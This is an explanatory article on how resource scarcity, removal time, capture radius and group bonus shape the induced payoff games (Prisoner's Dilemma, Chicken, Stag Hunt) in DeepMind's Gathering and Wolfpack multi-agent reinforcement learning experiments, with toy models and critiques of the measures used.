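# How resource scarcity and other settings change the game that trained agents play in Gathering and Wolfpack

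## Social dilemmas and the game that trained policies induce

Gathering and Wolfpack are small video games, set on a two-dimensional grid, whose players are programs that learn by trial and error. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced both in 2017 to study when self-interested learners cooperate and when they come into conflict. In Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey, and a kill can bring a larger reward when both wolves are nearby.

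In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents on many versions of each game, changing a setting each time (a parameter sweep). They recorded how often the agents attacked each other or hunted together. They also asked which classic game from game theory the agents are playing when their trained behaviours are reduced to a single choice between cooperating and defecting.

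### Four payoffs and four inequalities

A social dilemma is a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate, but each has a reason to defect. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's plain-language account of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) describe two suspects held by police in separate cells. If both keep silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, either from one year to none or from three to two. But if both suspects reason this way, each serves two years instead of the one they would have served if both had kept silent.

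The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view of the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality. The conflict does not depend on selfishness, because people who rationally pursue any goals, even generous ones, may each achieve less of what they want than if they had not pursued those goals individually.

A game of this form, in which each player makes one choice and a table gives the payoffs, is a matrix game. When both players have the same two options and the same stakes, four numbers fill the table:

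- R, the reward each gets when both cooperate
- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator

With years in prison as negative payoffs, the suspects' numbers are R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0. Leibo and colleagues count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

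1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. There is some reason to defect.

The third condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that two players do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other, which would give each an average of (T + S)/2. If T were 7, S were 0 and R were 3, taking turns would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. The suspects' payoffs meet the condition, because 2R is −2 and T + S is −3.

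The fourth condition contains the two quantities that matter most for Gathering and Wolfpack. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the gain from not being exploited by a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines them the same way and expressly excludes any thought or emotion that the everyday words suggest. The same caution applies to neural networks, because "the agents defected out of greed" can sound like a finding about motives when it only describes payoffs.

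Leibo and colleagues give three example tables, one for each way of meeting the fourth condition.

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A short calculation shows what the signs do. Suppose a player expects the partner to cooperate with probability p. Defecting instead of cooperating then changes the player's expected payoff by

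p × greed + (1 − p) × fear.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma table this comes to 1 for every value of p, so defecting is better whatever a player believes about the partner. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, it comes to 2p − 1, so defecting is better only if the partner is more likely than not to give way. The worst outcome is for neither to give way. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare alone, it comes to 1 − 2p, so going for the hare is better only if the partner will probably not turn up for the stag. Mutual cooperation in a Stag Hunt is therefore difficult to reach, but it is stable once it exists because neither hunter gains by leaving it.

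If greed and fear are both zero or negative, nobody has a reason to defect, so the game is not a dilemma. Players with unequal abilities each need their own payoff table. In that case, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts the game as a dilemma only if greed is positive for both players or fear is positive for both.

### From a single choice to a policy

An agent in Gathering has eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps. There is no separate action for cooperating, so an observer can judge whether an agent has cooperated only after watching a long run of its actions.

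Formally, such a setting is a Markov game. It consists of a set of states (where everyone is and which apples are on the map), the actions open to each player, a rule giving the probability of each next state based on the current state and the players' joint action, and a reward for each player at each step. Players in Gathering and Wolfpack see only part of the state, through a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. A matrix game is the special case with one state, which both players see in full.

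A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Its value to the agent is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Leibo and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one.

The agents found their policies through reinforcement learning, that is, by acting, receiving rewards and adjusting. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, set out the standard method, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step, having received reward r and arrived in state s′, it nudges the estimate:

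Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, α scales the update, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. Repeated updates can give value to an action that has no reward of its own. In Gathering, hitting a rival with the beam gives no reward, but if the states that follow, with the rival gone, tend to be good for collecting apples, some of their value passes back to the shot.

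Gathering has too many possible observations for a table of value estimates, so each agent used a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the agent's view and estimates the value of each action. The default network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Early in training, the agent chose every action at random. The share of random actions then fell to one in ten, and the agent otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. It learned from a store of recent experience, which held 100,000 transitions by default, with new ones replacing old ones.

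The two agents were independent learners. Each had its own network, learned from its own reward, and treated the other as part of the environment. That environment changes as the other agent learns, and Du and colleagues point out that performance suffers when a learning method ignores such changes. Leibo and colleagues accepted this drawback because they wanted to describe what a given learning rule leads to rather than find the best rule. They call the assumption a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents do not reason about each other's learning. It would therefore be inaccurate to describe the agents as plotting or expecting betrayal.

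In this setting, "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, and a policy can do either to a greater or lesser degree. One policy might fire the beam twice in an episode, another fifty times. Leibo and colleagues therefore classify policies using a measure of behaviour and two cut-off values. If the measure is aggressiveness, policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither group. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) uses the same rule. The researcher chooses the cut-offs, and a different choice changes which policies are compared.

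### Extracting the induced game

With two groups of policies in hand, one can ask what table of payoffs they generate. The result is the induced game, which the papers call the empirical payoff matrix. The procedure runs like this:

1. Train agents under different settings of the game, so that they end up behaving differently.
2. Use the behavioural measure to form a cooperative set and a defecting set.
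3. Draw policies from the sets and let them play each other for a whole episode, in all four pairings: two cooperators, two defectors, and the mixed pair both ways round.
4. Enter each player's reward in the matching cell, and repeat until the averages settle. They are the estimates of R, P, S and T.
5. Check the four inequalities. If they hold, the signs of greed and fear give the type of dilemma.

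A Markov game that passes the last step for at least one starting state is what Leibo and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two peaceful policies in Gathering collect R = 60 apples each per episode and two aggressive ones collect P = 35 each, while in a mixed match the aggressive policy collects T = 70 and the peaceful one S = 20. Then greed is 10, fear is 15, the other three conditions hold, and the induced game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If apples grow back faster, the payoffs might instead be R = 90, P = 70, T = 85 and S = 75. Greed and fear are then both −5, and the game is no longer a social dilemma, because the time an agent spends aiming reduces the number of apples it collects, whichever policy the other agent follows.

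In practice, Leibo and colleagues took a shortcut at the second step, labelling agents by the settings they had trained in rather than by their individual behaviour. They drew the two sets from opposite ends of the sweep. In Gathering, for instance, the cooperators were agents trained where apples were plentiful and tagging removed a rival only briefly. These agents were on the whole less aggressive by the behavioural measure, which justified the choice. Leibo and colleagues then estimated a table for each combination of settings they tested.

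Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, survey the wider family of methods that estimate a payoff table from simulation data instead of specifying it in advance. They stress that the resulting empirical game is a model that differs from the underlying game, because its payoffs come from noisy or sparse samples and it typically covers only some of the possible strategies. For Gathering and Wolfpack, the missing strategies are the more serious problem, since running more episodes reduces the noise but does not add strategies to the table. For example, a two-by-two table of peaceful and aggressive policies doesn't show how well a policy would do if it gathered apples peacefully and fired only at a partner that had fired first. A "Prisoner's Dilemma" result therefore means that the sampled aggressive policies earn more than the sampled peaceful ones against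 either kind of partner. It does not establish that aggression is the best strategy in the full game.

With more than two players, the payoff table gains a dimension for each extra player, and Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram. The diagram plots two curves, the average payoff to a cooperator and to a defector, against the number of other players who cooperate. Fear means that the defector's curve is higher when few others cooperate, and greed means that it is higher when many do. Their definition of a social dilemma has no counterpart to the turn-taking condition, 2R > T + S, so it is slightly more permissive than the two-player definition.

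Hughes and colleagues also obtained their two sets by changing the environment to force the behaviour, rather than sorting agents by behaviour after training. In a game of harvesting apples that regrow only near other apples, they made cooperators by blocking some agents from picking where few apples were left. In a game where a polluted water supply stops apples from growing, they made free-riders by taking away the ability to clean the water.

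With language models, a written instruction can also make an agent a cooperator or a defector. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested extended versions of those two games with five copies of the model GPT-6-Luna. Some copies were prompted to care about the whole group's total score, and the others to care only about their own. In the harvesting game, defectors earned more however many of the others cooperated, so greed and fear were both present. The cleaning game had greed without fear, which is the pattern of Chicken. A lone cleaner among defectors did better than a defector in a group where nobody had the cooperative prompt, because apples grow only if someone cleans. These labels are based on the agents' prompts, and the defector's prompt did not forbid cleaning, so a "defector" may well have done some.

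### What agents learn and what the table pays

Varying one setting can answer two separate questions. The first is how the setting changes what agents learn to do. To find out, researchers train new agents at each value and measure their behaviour, such as how often they fire the beam in Gathering or how many wolves are present at a kill in Wolfpack. The second is how the setting changes the payoff table, whose four numbers come from matches between policies already sorted into cooperators and defectors. The two answers are easy to confuse, especially since the same paper reports both.

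The inference fails because a learning agent starts from random movement and adjusts action by action towards whatever has earned reward so far. It never sees the payoff table or chooses between two finished policies. Aggression might be worthwhile but so hard to carry out that a small network never gets good at it. The agents would then look peaceful, even though the induced game could still be a Prisoner's Dilemma. A setting could also turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma with no visible effect, if the agents had already settled into mutual defection. Or it could raise greed from 1 to 20 without changing the type of game, and the larger gain might make defection easy to discover.

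This gap is central to Leibo and colleagues' argument. They found that giving the agents larger networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, even though both games can induce a Prisoner's Dilemma and would look like the same situation to a theorist who saw only the payoff tables. In their blog post, they say the advantage of the new framework is that it accounts for how hard a strategy is to learn as well as its outcome.

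The two questions are not fully independent, because the payoffs in the table come from policies produced by training. Under the same rules, agents with better aim would raise T, and agents better at dodging would raise S. The induced game therefore depends on both the rules and the population of trained policies.

The type of game is also a coarse summary, because it records the signs of greed and fear but not their size. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) proposes a finer measure, which estimates how far individual and collective incentives diverge by training agents that exchange part of their rewards. The paper applied this measure to Melting Pot, a widely used suite of multi-agent games, and found that some of the environments it tested were not social dilemmas. It leaves for future work how making resources scarcer affects the measure.

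## Gathering: how fast apples return and how long a tagged rival is gone

Players in Gathering earn 1 point for every apple they step on. The apple then disappears and returns after a set number of frames. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a rival hit twice is tagged and removed from the game for a set time. Tagging doesn't change either player's points, so an agent can benefit from it only by collecting apples while the rival is gone.

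Some related games deduct points for shooting. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used a version of the cleaning game in which a penalty shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. In Gathering, a shot only uses up the shooter's time step. Players in Gathering also cannot permanently damage the supply of apples, because each apple returns on its own timer. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), by contrast, regrowth depends on how many apples remain nearby.

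### Two settings with confusing labels

Leibo and colleagues varied two numbers. The first, the apple respawn time (N_apple), is the number of frames until a collected apple returns. A larger number means scarcer apples, although one figure caption labels it "abundance" and another labels it "scarcity". If a map has k places where apples grow, the players can collect at most about k apples every N_apple frames, so doubling the respawn time halves the largest possible harvest.

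The other number is the removal time, N_tagged, which is how many frames a tagged player spends out of the game. A longer removal time makes a successful attack more rewarding, because the player who fired gets longer alone with the apples for the same two hits. Leibo and colleagues call this setting "conflict-cost", which suggests that a high value should discourage fighting, but the tagged player is the one who loses the time. Two agents that keep tagging each other both lose time, but each learns only from its own reward, and they have no way to agree to stop.

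The researchers trained separate agents for each combination of the two settings, for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. When Leibo and colleagues write in their blog post that the agents learn to tag each other "as the number of apples is reduced", they are comparing agents trained with plentiful apples to different agents trained with scarce ones, not describing one pair whose behavior changed as apples ran out. The experiment did not test how either group would react to a shortage that began after training.

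### How often the agents fired

Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness by the beam-use rate, which is the number of beam actions over a stretch of play divided by the time both agents were in the game. By the end of training, this rate was higher where apples returned more slowly or a tagged player stayed away longer.

Leibo and colleagues describe the combined effect of the two settings slightly inconsistently. Their text links high aggression to scarce apples *or* long removal, but a figure caption links it to scarce apples *and* long removal. The two versions differ on mixed cases, such as scarce apples with a very short removal. The toy model below gives a reason to prefer the caption's version.

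The differences between settings appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Where the beam-use rate changed with further learning, it almost always rose. This suggests that agents in plentiful environments were not just slower to discover the beam and about to catch up, although a run of fixed length could miss a much slower drift. In the most plentiful settings, where apples returned faster than one agent could collect them, agents did not learn to attack however much weight they gave to future rewards.

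Leibo and colleagues do not say, in the text or the captions, how many independent training runs are behind each value, and they describe no error bars. Runs of the same experiment can end very differently because chance affects both the starting network and the early experience. For example, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* repeated its training with five random seeds, and in one of its seven-player games, with agents keeping 46 percent of their own rewards, the average collective reward was 208 with a standard deviation of 231. Chance is unlikely to explain a trend across a whole range of separately trained agents in Gathering, but it could easily explain a small difference between two neighbouring settings.

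Leibo and colleagues predict from the game that conflict may emerge from competition for scarce resources and is less likely when resources are plentiful. The sweep supports this prediction for these learning agents, but applying it to people needs separate evidence. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that laboratory experiments with human participants had not yet supported models of this kind. They then ran one with the cleaning game. Groups of five people kept the river clean when they could identify each other and track each other's contributions, but failed when they were anonymous. The researchers reproduced this pattern with learning agents only after adding an internal reward for reputation. Their experiment varied anonymity but not scarcity, so it does not test the prediction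 from Gathering.

### The induced games

For some combinations of respawn time and removal time, the induced game was not a social dilemma. The games that were social dilemmas were usually Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Leibo and colleagues explain greed by the temptation to take out the rival and collect all the apples, and fear by the danger of being taken out. Shooting at an aggressive rival takes time away from collecting, but they say that two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time because it never removes its rival. Each player therefore gets a higher payoff from mutual defection than from being exploited (P > S).

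The published summary of these games is a scatter plot with fear on one axis and greed on the other. The caption identifies which region holds which type of game but does not link any point to the respawn and removal times that produced it. The plot therefore supports the claim that Gathering mostly induces Prisoner's Dilemmas, but not more specific claims, such as that slower apple respawning turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

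### A toy model of the payoffs

A small calculation with invented numbers can suggest what such a link might look like.

Suppose apples appear at a total rate of L per step, and one agent can collect at most 1 per step. Apples that nobody collects immediately go to waste. (This roughly matches Gathering, where the timer for a new apple starts only when a player takes the old one.) A peaceful agent only collects. An aggressive agent repeats a 30-step cycle in which it aims for 5 steps, collecting nothing, and then has 25 steps without its rival.

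When L is between 1 and 2, the average payoffs per step are as follows:

- R = L/2, because two peaceful agents share all the apples.
- T = 25/30 ≈ 0.83, because the aggressor collects 1 apple per step for 25 of the 30 steps.
- S = 5/30 ≈ 0.17, because the victim collects only while the aggressor is aiming.
- P = 25/60 ≈ 0.42, because two aggressors waste 5 steps aiming and then take turns at being the one left in the game.

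At L = 1.5, R is 0.75, greed is 0.08, and fear is 0.25. The other three conditions also hold, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At L = 2, R rises to 1. An agent with a peaceful partner already collects as fast as it can, so it can't earn more by being aggressive. There is no greed but there is still fear, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. The switch comes at L = 5/3, where R equals T.

At L = 1, greed and fear are both positive, but the game narrowly fails the definition of a social dilemma. The third condition requires 2R to be greater than T + S, and here both equal 1, since R is 0.5. They are equal because one agent alone can now collect every apple that grows, so attacking a peaceful rival moves apples from one player to the other without reducing the total. The same holds for any lower supply, because all four payoffs shrink in proportion. If a lone agent missed even a few apples,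 T + S would fall below 2R and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

In the model, attacking is therefore most tempting when it reduces the joint harvest least. With L = 2, a single aggressor cuts the joint harvest from 2 apples per step to 1. With L = 1, a single aggressor does not reduce the joint harvest of 1 apple per step, and two aggressors reduce it only to 0.83.

The removal time can vary too. If a tagged agent stays away for N steps, then T = N/(N + 5), S = 5/(N + 5), and P is half of T. Fear is positive when removal lasts more than twice as long as aiming (N > 10). Greed is positive when N/(N + 5) is larger than L/2.

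| Supply L | Removal time N | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Induced game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Fails 2R > T + S |
| 1.5 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 25 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.25 | Stag Hunt |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.06 | Stag Hunt |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | No dilemma |

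In this model, greed arises only when apples are scarce and a tagged rival is gone for a long time. At L = 2, it cannot arise at any removal time, because T never exceeds 1. A removal time of 5 also rules it out, however scarce the apples are, because an aggressor spends as long aiming as it spends alone and gets at most half of the apples. This fits the version in Leibo and colleagues' caption, where aggression comes from the two settings in combination.

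The toy model also shows how agents can behave peacefully even when the payoff table still contains a reason to defect. Leibo and colleagues say that agents have no motivation to attack when apples are extremely plentiful. In the model, this is true of an agent whose partner is peaceful. But fear stays at 0.25 however many apples there are, because a peaceful agent that meets an aggressor still loses 25 of every 30 steps. Two agents that learn together when apples are plentiful may rarely meet an aggressor, so fear would have little influence on what they learn.

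The model assumes that victims never dodge, that aggressors always hit after 5 steps, and that policies do not change with the supply of apples. Real trained policies differ in all these ways, so the exact boundaries between the types of game would also be different.

### What the beam-use rate measures

The beam-use rate is a proxy for attacking. It counts shots whether or not they hit, so an agent with poor aim can score higher than an accurate one. If one agent needs two shots to remove its rival and another needs ten, the second fires five times as many shots for the same effect.

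A more serious problem is that an agent loses little by firing when there is nothing to collect. Firing delays a point if an apple is one step away, but the agent may lose nothing by firing if the nearest apple will not return for another 30 frames. A small error in its value estimates could then be enough to make it choose to fire. These moments are more common when apples return more slowly, so beam use could rise with scarcity even if the agents had learned nothing about the advantage of removing a rival.

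Varying the removal time partly checks whether the agents learned to attack. With the respawn time held fixed, a longer removal makes a successful attack more valuable but does not reduce what an agent loses by firing idly. Beam use also rose with removal time, which is therefore better evidence of learned attacking than its rise with scarcity. A more direct check would be to train agents with a beam that has no effect and measure how often they fire it at each respawn time. Leibo and colleagues report no such control.

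Even the check with removal time depends on how beam use is measured. Leibo and colleagues divide the number of beam actions by the time when both agents were playing, but they do not make clear whether they count shots fired while the rival was away. Suppose an agent fires on 5 percent of steps regardless of what is happening, which makes 50 shots in a 1,000-step episode. If all 50 shots count, its measured rate is 10 percent (50 out of 500) when the rival is away for half of the episode and 25 percent (50 out of 200) when the rival is away for 80 percent of it, although the agent's behaviour has not changed. If only shots fired with both players present count, the rate is 5 percent in both cases.

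Agents also fire the beam through random exploration. Late in training, one action in ten is still chosen at random from eight options, so an agent whose network never favoured the beam would fire it on 1.25 percent of steps, or about 12 times in a full episode. This minimum rate is the same in every setting, so it cannot produce the trend, but a low rate recorded during training could come from a network that never favours the beam.

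Gallego used a different measure, called peace, in a ten-player version of Gathering where both apples and tagged players return after 25 steps. Peace is the average number of players in the game at any moment. It ignores shots that miss, so it captures the damage from attacks better than the beam-use rate does. But it would be a poor measure for comparing removal times, because a longer removal lowers it even when the players' behavior doesn't change. In the toy model, the same lone aggressor leaves an average of 1.5 players in the game with a removal time of 5 and 1.17 with a removal time of 25.

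In Gallego's experiment, players also shot each other without an incentive to exploit anyone. Language models wrote a program for the players and revised it three times after feedback on its results. All ten players ran the same program, and the models were told to maximise the average reward per player, so a tagged rival's lost apples counted against the average that the program was meant to raise. When the feedback included social measures such as peace and equality, the models wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. When it contained only the reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. The apples and the removal time were the same in both conditions, so a high rate of firing is not enough to show that firing increases reward.

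### Policies from the two ends of the sweep

The induced games also have a weakness, because the cooperators and defectors were trained at opposite ends of the sweep. The defectors, trained with scarce apples and long removal, fire more often, but the two groups probably differ in other ways. For example, agents trained with scarce apples may be good at waiting where an apple is about to return, a skill that agents trained with plentiful apples may never have learned. In the payoff table, all such differences count as part of "cooperating" and "defecting".

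The researchers used the same two groups of agents for every table, so in many matches one or both players faced conditions unlike those they had trained in. The toy model shows how this could change the type of game. At L = 1.8, two peaceful agents each collect 0.90 apples per step, greed is −0.07, and the game is a Stag Hunt. If the peaceful agents had learned in a richer environment and collected 10 percent less than they could in this one, R would fall to 0.81, greed would rise to 0.02, and the same rules would seem to induce a Prisoner's Dilemma. Attacking would appear beneficial only because the attackers were being compared with poorly adapted cooperators.

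The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Aggressors trained when apples were scarce may keep aiming at their rival even when apples are plentiful, in which case their results would understate what an attacker suited to those conditions could achieve. Without tables based on differently chosen policies, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) kept Gathering's environment fixed and changed the agents' rewards instead. Apples respawned after 40 frames, and tagged agents were removed for 20. During training, each agent received its own reward plus a fraction of the other agent's. A fraction of 0 produced the defecting policy, and a fraction of 0.5 produced the cooperating one. Wang and colleagues also blended the two policies in different proportions to get intermediate degrees of cooperation,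 then played the resulting policies against each other.

The pair earned more in total when both agents were more cooperative, but with any given partner, an agent individually earned more by being less cooperative, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Differences in scarcity cannot have produced this pattern, because both kinds of agent trained with the same supply of apples. The result is good evidence that the Prisoner's Dilemma in Gathering is more than a by-product of how Leibo and colleagues chose their policies. But it covers only one combination of settings, so it cannot show where the game changes from one type to another.

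Wang and colleagues avoided the earlier method of changing the environment to produce cooperators because it requires understanding the environment thoroughly in advance and being able to modify the game. Changing the rewards also has a drawback, because an agent rewarded for its partner's success may stop making an effort. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes the same problem of "lazy" agents and addresses it by training the agents alone first, adding other players one at a time, and only then increasing the share of reward that they exchange. A lazy cooperator would lower R and make defection look more attractive than it is, much like a cooperator from the wrong environment.

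Another option is to keep more than two groups of policies. In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) treated each trained agent as a separate strategy when they analysed games such as Go and StarCraft II. Because the results depend on which policies they included, they sampled a diverse set and ran a sensitivity analysis. A similar test for Gathering would be to redraw the two groups using different cut-offs and check whether each setting still produced the same type of game.

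Wellman and colleagues describe a further step, in which researchers use the current payoff table to decide which new strategies to add and then run more simulations. An obvious candidate for Gathering is a policy that responds to the other player's behaviour. Wang and colleagues built an agent that estimates how cooperative the other player is from its recent moves, then responds with a slightly more cooperative policy. In Gathering, the most useful clue for this estimate was how often the other player fired its beam.

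When two of these agents played each other, they reached full cooperation even if both began by defecting. Against an opponent that switched between cooperating and defecting, the agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than they would have if the agent had always defected. These results come from the version of Gathering in which the fixed policies formed a Prisoner's Dilemma.

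## Wolfpack: how near a partner must be and what a joint kill pays

In Wolfpack, an agent gains from having the other wolf close by, whereas in Gathering it can gain by removing the other player. Two wolves chase a third player, the prey, and a kill happens when either wolf touches it. Only wolves within a set distance of the prey at that moment receive a reward, which is larger if both are there.

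Leibo and colleagues explain the rule by saying that a lone wolf can bring down the prey but may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can protect it better. In the game, a wolf that makes a lone kill receives a reward of r_lone. When the kill is joint, each wolf receives r_team, including one that only stood nearby.

### Two settings and one measure

Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius, which is how close to the prey a wolf must be at the kill to share the reward, and the group bonus, which is r_team divided by r_lone. The capture zone is a diamond centred on the prey. They describe the reward as "proportional" to the number of wolves in the zone. Taken literally, that would fix the bonus at 2, but they trained agents with a range of bonuses.

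Cooperation is measured by the average number of wolves inside the capture radius per kill. With two wolves, this average is 1 plus the share of kills that were joint, so 1.3 wolves per kill means that 30 percent of kills were joint. The published charts show 2 minus this average, which is the share of lone kills, so lower values mean more cooperation.

The number of wolves per capture rose with both the group bonus and the capture radius. Leibo and colleagues saw the wolves cooperate in two ways. Sometimes the wolves found each other first and then hunted together. At other times, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner to arrive before making the kill. The researchers do not report how often each style appeared or which settings produced it.

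For the induced games, Leibo and colleagues took cooperators from environments with a large radius and bonus, and defectors from those where both were small. The resulting games included Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the dilemmas in Gathering were mostly Prisoner's Dilemmas. As with Gathering, the published plot does not show which settings produced which games.

### How the same rules can induce three different games

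A wolf may defect because cooperating takes time, even though having a partner nearby never reduces its reward for a kill. A wolf that waits for its partner makes fewer kills, and a wolf that is still far away gets nothing if the other strikes first. The two cooperative styles carry these risks to different degrees. A toy model, with invented numbers rather than estimates from Leibo and colleagues' data, shows how much that could matter.

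Suppose a new prey appears after every kill, and the first wolf to reach it gets there in one unit of time. A wolf that kills alone gets a reward of 1, and each wolf in a joint kill gets the group bonus, b. The capture radius is so small that a partner is never inside it by accident. A defector kills the prey as soon as it reaches it. Two defectors each make half of the kills, so P, the reward each wolf gets when both defect, is 0.5 per unit of time.

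Cooperators may instead find the prey and wait for a partner. The first to arrive waits one more unit of time, so two such cooperators make a joint kill every two units, and R = b/2. When one of them hunts with a defector, it arrives first in half of the hunts. The defector then arrives and makes the kill, and both receive b. In the other half, the defector arrives first, kills the prey alone and receives 1. One hunt of each kind takes three units in total, so T = (b + 1)/3 and S = b/3.

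Cooperators that meet before hunting take one unit of time to find each other and one to hunt, so R is again b/2. But a defector makes a lone kill every unit while such a cooperator is trying to join it, so T = 1 and S = 0.

| Cooperative style | Bonus b | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Induced game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find and wait | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.10 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
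| Find and wait | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.03 | −0.10 | Chicken |
| Find and wait | 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | −0.17 | −0.50 | No dilemma |
| Meet first | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Meet first | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Meet first | 3 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 | Stag Hunt |

A large enough bonus removes greed in both styles, because two cooperators then earn more than a defector can earn against a cooperator. It removes fear only if the cooperator waits beside the prey. That wolf still collects the bonus when a defector makes the kill, so it does better than it would by defecting too if the bonus is large enough. A wolf that is looking for its partner collects nothing, however large the bonus. If the trained cooperators in Wolfpack included both kinds, the same radius and bonus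 could therefore produce different games depending on which wolves were playing.

The effect of the capture radius is harder to predict. A wider radius makes accidental joint kills more common, which helps defectors as well as cooperators, but it also shortens the wait, because the partner only has to reach the edge of the zone. The next table starts from the find-and-wait wolves with a bonus of 1.8 and makes one of these changes at a time.

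| Change | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Induced game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.03 | −0.10 | Chicken |
| Partner is already in the zone half of the time | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| Waiting takes half as long | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.12 | −0.08 | −0.22 | No dilemma |

Increasing the radius in the actual game produces more accidental joint kills and shortens the wait for a partner. Accidental joint kills make waiting less worthwhile, since defectors often get the bonus anyway, but a shorter wait reduces what an agent gives up by cooperating. The model therefore does not predict whether a larger radius will favor cooperation or defection.

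As in Gathering, using policies trained under other settings could distort the tables. Cooperators trained with a wide radius may have learned that eight squares away is close enough. In a game with a radius of 3, many of the kills they coordinate would then count as lone kills, which would lower R.

### Being near the kill and helping with the hunt

Accidental joint kills also distort the measure of cooperation, because a larger radius counts more wolves as present even if their behaviour doesn't change. If the partner's distance from the prey at the kill were equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, a radius of 3 would include the partner in 3 kills out of 20, for an average of 1.15 wolves per capture. A radius of 10 would include it in 10 out of 20, for an average of 1.5. The effect could be stronger on a grid, where a diamond reaching 3 steps from its centre covers 25 squares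 and one reaching 10 steps covers 221. A partner wandering at random over a large map would be almost nine times as likely to be inside the larger diamond.

Changing the group bonus does not affect how kills are counted, so the rise in wolves per capture with the bonus is better evidence of learned cooperation than the rise with the radius.

Researchers could separate learning from counting by recording wolves trained with a radius of 3 and scoring the same recordings as if the radius had been 10. In the example, the score would rise from 1.15 to 1.5. If wolves trained with a radius of 10 scored 1.8, counting would explain 0.35 of the increase and learning the other 0.3. Leibo and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

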